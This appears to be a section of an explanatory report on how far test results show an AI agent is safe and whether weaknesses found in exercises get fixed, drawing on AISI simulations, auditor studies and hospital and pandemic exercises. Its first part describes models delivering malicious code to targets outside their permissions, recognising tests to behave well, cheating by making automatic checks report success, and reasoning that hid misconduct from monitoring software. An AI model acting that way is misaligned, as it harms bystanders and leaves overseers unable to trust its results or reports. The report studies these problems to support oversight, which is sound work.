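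### Why good behaviour in a test is weak evidence

AISI also invented 100 hacking exercises, run entirely in simulation, to see how common such attacks are. Each had a permitted target and unrelated people whom the model was not supposed to interfere with. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to one of those people, and the main reason it gave when it didn't go through with an attack.

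| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

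Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked too difficult, so it might well do worse where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 gave a better reason, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models were simply better at recognizing the test.

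Passing a test is much weaker evidence that an AI agent is safe if an unsafe agent would probably have recognized the test. Suppose Eastmere's managers want an agent to handle claims and think it equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe agent would pass 99% of tests. An unsafe agent would pass every test it recognized and fail 60% of the others. If an unsafe agent never recognized a test, it would pass 40% of them, and a single pass would raise the probability that the managers' agent is safe from 50% to 71%. If an unsafe agent recognized nine tests in ten, it would pass 94%, and a single pass would raise the probability only to 51%. Repeating the test would add little if the agent recognized the same scenario every time.

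The developers and testers acknowledge this limit. UK AISI found that some newer models behaved better in its simulated laboratory, but wrote that this was "not sufficient to conclude that models will never undermine safety work" in the real world. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

### A paragraph can change the score

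A model's score also depends on who wrote the scenario, which is now often the work of another AI model. In Petri, a widely used open-source tool, an *auditor* model invents a situation and simulates everything in it, including the user and the computer. The *target* model works on the task, and other models judge what it did. AISI used a version of Petri for its 100 exercises.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results change when the auditor gets extra material. One of the auditor's tasks was to find out whether the target, a programming assistant, would cheat by making a project's automatic checks report success without doing the work. Some auditors received the code of a real software project as inspiration. Others received records of the target's behavior in a published test of cheating, with a one-paragraph summary of that test.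 Three AI judges scored cheating from 1 to 10, and the table gives average scores, nearly all over 20 runs.

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Real code | Past records and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol tests DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol tests Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 tests DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 tests Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

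Grok 4.5 therefore looks almost perfectly honest or thoroughly dishonest depending on its auditor and what the auditor has read. Most of the increase in the last column appeared even when the auditor received only the one-paragraph summary. But the past records and summary made no clear difference when Slater and colleagues used different words to describe cheating. They also found no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests.

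The real code was meant to make scenarios more convincing, and in two of ten comparisons it did. With Grok 4.5 as auditor, the judges' average realism rating in the cheating tests rose from 6.8 to 8.3 out of 10 for one target and from 6.3 to 7.5 for the other. In the other eight comparisons, realism started at 7.4 or higher and changed by at most 0.6. These ratings are shaky because the judges barely agreed about realism (Krippendorff's alpha was at most 0.15), although Slater and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the narrow range of scores. No human rated the scenarios.

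Cheating fell most in the two cases where realism rose. If the targets had been behaving well only because they recognized a test, a more convincing scenario should have led to more cheating. Slater and colleagues suggest that the code may have made the auditor less inventive, or that models take more shortcuts in tasks that look like toys. For someone testing an agent at Eastmere, realistic files would make the test too gentle under the first explanation and fairer under the second. Running the same scenario with a fixed script, so that the auditor can't improvise, would help separate the two explanations.

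Slater and colleagues advise trying several auditor models before a study begins. It would also be sensible to publish the auditor's full instructions with every score, since readers can't compare two models' results without knowing whether their auditors had the same instructions.

### When a bad result still counts

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that misconduct in a test is important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. A good result may only mean that the model recognized the test, and a developer could try to dismiss a bad result the same way, by saying that its model attacked only because it knew nobody was real. But models can also make this claim in real use. In the July incident, the model said that a real person was simulated.

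The Eastmere example also supports them. An unsafe agent that recognizes nine tests in ten will fail only 6% of the time, but that is still six times as often as a safe agent, which fails 1% of the time. A single failure would therefore raise the probability that the agent is unsafe from 50% to 86%.

Their argument is strongest when the conduct would be wrong even in a simulation. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's model attacked unrelated targets more often than its predecessors did. In 89% of runs, the model correctly stated in its reasoning that the responses it received were fabricated, so it is hard to say how often it would attack real targets. But it still broke the limits set in its instructions. That is worrying for an agency that needs an agent to stay within its permissions, even if the agent could tell that the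 victims were fictional.

The argument is weaker when the fictional scenario makes the conduct acceptable. Bluffing is part of a wargame, and a model that suspends an invented claimant's payment has broken no rule if the tester told it to try out the suspend button. A bad result is also poor evidence of how often something would go wrong, because an auditor can search for the situation most likely to make the model misbehave. The same model scored both 1.7 and 6.1, so at least one of those scores doesn't reflect its normal rate of cheating.

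So a failure in a test can justify limiting what an agent may do, even though nobody knows how common such failures will be. Eastmere could let the agent recommend suspensions but not carry them out, then compare its recommendations on real claims with what it did in the test. Its managers should check the agent's actions as well as its explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitoring software would probably have missed Mythos 5's misconduct, because the model's reasoning made the misconduct sound harmless.

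## Are the weaknesses that exercises find put right?

The weaknesses that exercises find often aren't fixed, even when the exercise was realistic and the people who ran it were keen to fix them. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have gone back months after a simulation to ask what had changed. Two national exercises, held in the years before Hurricane Katrina and COVID-19, are less typical but much better documented.

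### Wrong needles and broken alarms

A *latent safety threat* is a flaw in a workplace that does no harm until something else goes wrong. For example, an emergency kit that contains only children's needles becomes dangerous when an adult nearby has a cardiac arrest. In situ simulation is good at finding such flaws because staff have to use the real equipment, phones and corridors.

*Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation to identify and mitigate latent safety threats* (Bentley, Meshel and colleagues, 2022) describes 74 simulated cardiac arrests at a New York hospital over two years. Staff knew that simulations would happen but not when, so they responded to each one as if it were real. The team recorded hundreds of problems, which amounted to 106 distinct threats: 41 in resources and organization, 36 in technical skills, 21 in equipment and 8 in medication. A bedside button labelled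 "Code Blue", the usual term for a cardiac arrest, called the nursing station instead of the cardiac arrest team. An airway trolley had no breathing tubes, although they were on its signed stocking list, so an audit of the lists would have missed the problem.

In another simulation, a doctor opened a kit for inserting a needle into bone and found only children's sizes. The team restocked it, and staff used it later that day on a real patient in cardiac arrest.

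*In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2023) reports 30 faults found in 36 unannounced simulations at four Danish hospitals, not counting mistakes in treatment. Of these, 25 affected what staff did for the simulated patient. Bedside alarms failed, lifts didn't respond to emergency calls, and one message sent the arrest team to the wrong place. Training in a simulation centre couldn't have revealed these faults, because a centre has its own alarms and staff don't have to find their way to the patient.

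A tube found missing during an exercise with a mannequin would also have been missing for a real patient, so this is strong evidence that exercises find real weaknesses. It is much weaker evidence of how often each weakness would harm someone.

### Simulated threats and real incidents

Staff at a children's intensive care unit in London held 201 simulation sessions between 2008 and 2015 and found 44 latent threats. *Mitigating Latent Threats Identified through an Embedded In Situ Simulation Program* (Knight, MacGloin and colleagues, 2018) compared these threats with 1,946 real incidents that the unit's staff had reported since 2007. Only 24 of the incidents, about 1%, resembled a threat from a simulation, and 34 of the threats (77%) never appeared in the incident reports.

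Knight and colleagues take this to mean that simulation finds problems that incident reports miss. It could also mean that the problems simulation finds seldom occur, and both explanations are probably partly right. The sessions rehearsed rare emergencies, while the incident reports mostly described everyday problems. Of the reported incidents that the researchers could categorize, 64% involved medication, mainly recording errors and spilt drugs, compared with 7% of the simulated threats. Staff also report only a minority of incidents, and they rarely report not knowing how to do something.

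At least some of the unlikely threats were real, though. During a simulated haemorrhage, staff collected the wrong blood. Before the team repeated the exercise, a real child on the unit received blood meant for another child. An agency that uses AI would therefore benefit from reading its complaints and appeals to learn about ordinary errors, and from running exercises to find out what would fail in an emergency.

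The simulations also seem to have led to better fixes than the incident reports did. Staff had reported three failures of an emergency buzzer, and the plan was for a manager to follow up. After the buzzer failed in a simulation, the unit began testing the system regularly, and nobody reported another failure. Nearly half of all incident reports had no action plan, and 62% of the planned actions were to tell staff something, for example by email. After simulations, more than half of the 43 improvements changed equipment or supplies. The comparison is a little unfair, because the unit had only 44 threats from the simulations to deal with, compared with almost 2,000 reported incidents.

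Of the 44 threats, 32 (73%) did not recur after the improvements. But the team didn't systematically retest its repairs, so some threats may have seemed fixed only because nobody repeated the scenario. Other threats did recur. For example, the unit changed its ordering after a simulation showed that the unit had run out of lines for monitoring patients' carbon dioxide, but staff later reported three similar problems.

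### Three months later in New Zealand

NetworkZ, a national programme in New Zealand, trains hospital teams with in situ simulations. After each course, a local clinician lists the safety threats it revealed. Weller, Fahey-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation*, asked these clinicians three months later which threats their hospitals had resolved. Across 20 courses at 15 hospitals, they reported that 78 of 278 threats (28%) had been resolved.

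| Type of threat | Number followed | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 46 | 22 (48%) |
| Environment, such as the layout of a room | 33 | 14 (42%) |
| Organization | 19 | 6 (32%) |
| Tasks | 51 | 14 (27%) |
| Staff | 47 | 11 (23%) |
| Teamwork | 77 | 9 (12%) |
| Other | 5 | 2 (40%) |

Part of the gap between equipment and teamwork may come from how the study measured success. A clinician can see that a new cable has arrived, but can't easily tell whether a team now communicates better. Weller and colleagues also describe organizational threats as hard to resolve, although 6 of the 19 were resolved, which is slightly better than average, and 19 is too few to draw a firm conclusion.

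Larger hospitals were less likely to make repairs. The odds of a repair fell by about 20% for each additional 100 beds, though the confidence interval only just excluded no effect. Interviews with 15 of the clinicians suggest that repairs were harder when they depended on other departments. One clinician from a small hospital said that the same staff ran the emergency department and the ward, so they didn't need anyone else's agreement. Elsewhere, a nurse asked the head of radiology about lead aprons and got no reply.

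Hospitals were not clearly more likely to resolve the more severe threats. Five researchers scored each threat for its likelihood and potential harm, and hospitals resolved 26% of the moderate threats, 30% of the high ones and 32% of the extreme ones (6 of 19). The researchers never gave the clinicians these scores, so the results don't mean that the clinicians ignored warnings. They suggest that, without a ranking, people fix the problems they are able to fix.

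The 28% figure is uncertain. Clinicians reported 885 threats, and the outcome of 607 of them is unknown. The true figure could be anywhere from 9%, if hospitals resolved none of those 607, to 77%, if they resolved all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but 28% may be too high, because clinicians who had made progress were probably readier to reply, and they judged their own success. On the other hand, three months is a short time to change anything that needs a new budget or another department's consent.

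Bentley and colleagues, by contrast, report that they mitigated all 106 threats they found. They counted steps such as extra training and referral to hospital leaders as mitigation, and one of their remedies, a diagram showing each team member's position, was still in development for most units. A hospital that counted only repairs proven by a repeat test would probably report a much lower figure.

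### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, more than 300 people met in Louisiana to plan for Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate committee report *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), the planners foresaw flooding throughout the city, hundreds of thousands of displaced people, and hospital generators that would fail before patients could leave. They thought 200,000 to 300,000 people would need evacuating after the storm, and they predicted 67,000 deaths, far more than Katrina caused.

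The exercise did not cover evacuation before the storm. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, considered the original proposal too expensive, so state officials cut that topic and five others. Officials later said that existing plans and studies already covered evacuation. One of those studies, from 2002, had found that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport.

Planning for the aftermath was still incomplete when Katrina arrived. Organizers postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of what it eventually committed to the project. When transport planners met in late July 2005, they reported that planning for buses and passengers was less than 10% done. Their timetable required 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be ready 50 hours before a storm. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, and no level of government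 arranged the rest. A contractor delivered a draft transport plan two days before Katrina hit.

Even so, the drafts helped. Rescuers followed the plan's idea of taking people from the water to dry ground, where others would pick them up and take them to medical centres. Thousands of people reached dry ground, but there was no transport to take them further, a stage the planners had barely begun to work on. Many waited there for days without food or water.

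### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, health services and local bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, which began in the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the exercise led to the conclusion that Britain's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Participants identified a lack of capacity in hospitals, social care and the management of deaths, and recognized how much support social care would need if hospitals moved patients into it.

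They had no chance to practise stopping the virus at the start, however, and no British exercise before COVID-19 tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Exercise Alice, held eight months before Cygnus, had come closer. It concerned MERS, which is caused by another coronavirus, and produced 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea's response and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department was supposed to assign the actions to people but never did, and it didn't complete the briefing or the planning for quarantine.

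After Cygnus, the government set up a board to carry out the 22 lessons. The board didn't meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for a possible no-deal Brexit. In June 2020, during the pandemic, 14 of the lessons were still incomplete. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry he had been reassured that "essentially everything was in hand because there was a structure".

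Preparing to leave the EU had some benefits, since the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff and built up stocks of medicines. The Inquiry also found that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway. The Inquiry concludes that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its exercises. That conclusion is convincing for social care, where officials had repeated warnings, but completing the Cygnus list alone would hardly have produced a mass testing system, which the exercise never tried.

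Pam and Cygnus are both well known because a disaster followed each of them. Nobody holds a public inquiry into unfinished repairs when no disaster follows, so these cases are good evidence of how repairs stall but not of how often they do.

### Giving a reviewer the power to stop a system

Eastmere's managers learned from their game that only the vendor could switch off the agency's fraud model after a faulty update. Suppose an officer in a later exercise notices such an update within 20 minutes and reports it at once. She can release payments one at a time, but no one at the agency can stop the model.

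This finding could easily stay on a list for years, because fixing it involves operations, IT, lawyers and the vendor. Eastmere could also mark it as closed after emailing officers a reminder to report problems promptly, even though the officer did report the problem promptly and it made no difference.

None of the hospital studies randomly assigned an owner or a budget to some findings and not others, so advice about repairs rests mostly on interviews, inquiries and a few repeat tests. The advice is fairly consistent that one person should be responsible for the repair and have authority over every department involved. In New Zealand, a nurse educator said it wasn't her job to tell anaesthetists which procedure to follow. At a hospital where the chief medical officer organized the simulations, problems quickly reached senior managers. Eastmere could choose its deputy chief executive, who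 can give orders to both operations and IT. The British government has made a similar change for risks such as pandemics. The Cabinet Office now leads work on them jointly with the responsible department, according to its *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025).

The deputy chief executive will need money to renegotiate the contract and pay for weekend cover. Eastmere should set some aside before the exercise, when nobody yet knows which department will have to ask for it. A small reserve would have covered the travel costs that delayed the planning for Pam.

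Eastmere could make part of the repair within a week by letting any officer pause all new suspensions in its own payment system, which doesn't require the vendor's help. Some fraudulent claims would get through over a weekend, but that is much less harmful than leaving thousands of honest claimants without money. Changing the contract might take three months. If that deadline passes, the model should be blocked from stopping payments until the change is made, which would give managers a strong reason to finish it.

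The Covid-19 Inquiry also recommended deadlines of three months after a national exercise for a published report and six months for an action plan setting out who will do what. The main days of Exercise Pegasus, a pandemic exercise with thousands of participants, ended on 30 October 2025, according to Hansard (2025), the record of debates in Parliament. Ministers then planned a recovery phase for summer 2026 and promised the report for the following winter (Hansard, 2026). Whether that breaks the three-month limit depends on when the exercise is taken to have ended, but those who took part in autumn 2025 will have waited more than a year for the full findings. The delay matters less because early findings had already informed the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*.

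Eastmere also needs to repeat the test, because a repair can fail in ways its designers didn't expect. After the simulated haemorrhage in London, the hospital wrote a new protocol, but when the team ran the exercise again, staff didn't know the protocol well and failed to order all the blood products. GAO's investigators obtained a licence for radioactive material even after regulators had introduced site visits. So Eastmere should close its finding only when a different officer, given no warning, stops a different faulty update on a Saturday. The organizers can measure how many payments the model stops before the officer succeeds.

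Until then, progress reports should list the most serious problems that remain. Suppose the exercise found ten problems and Eastmere has fixed nine, including an outdated phone list and a broken printer. "90% complete" would be accurate, but it would leave out the remaining problem, which is that the officer still can't stop the model.
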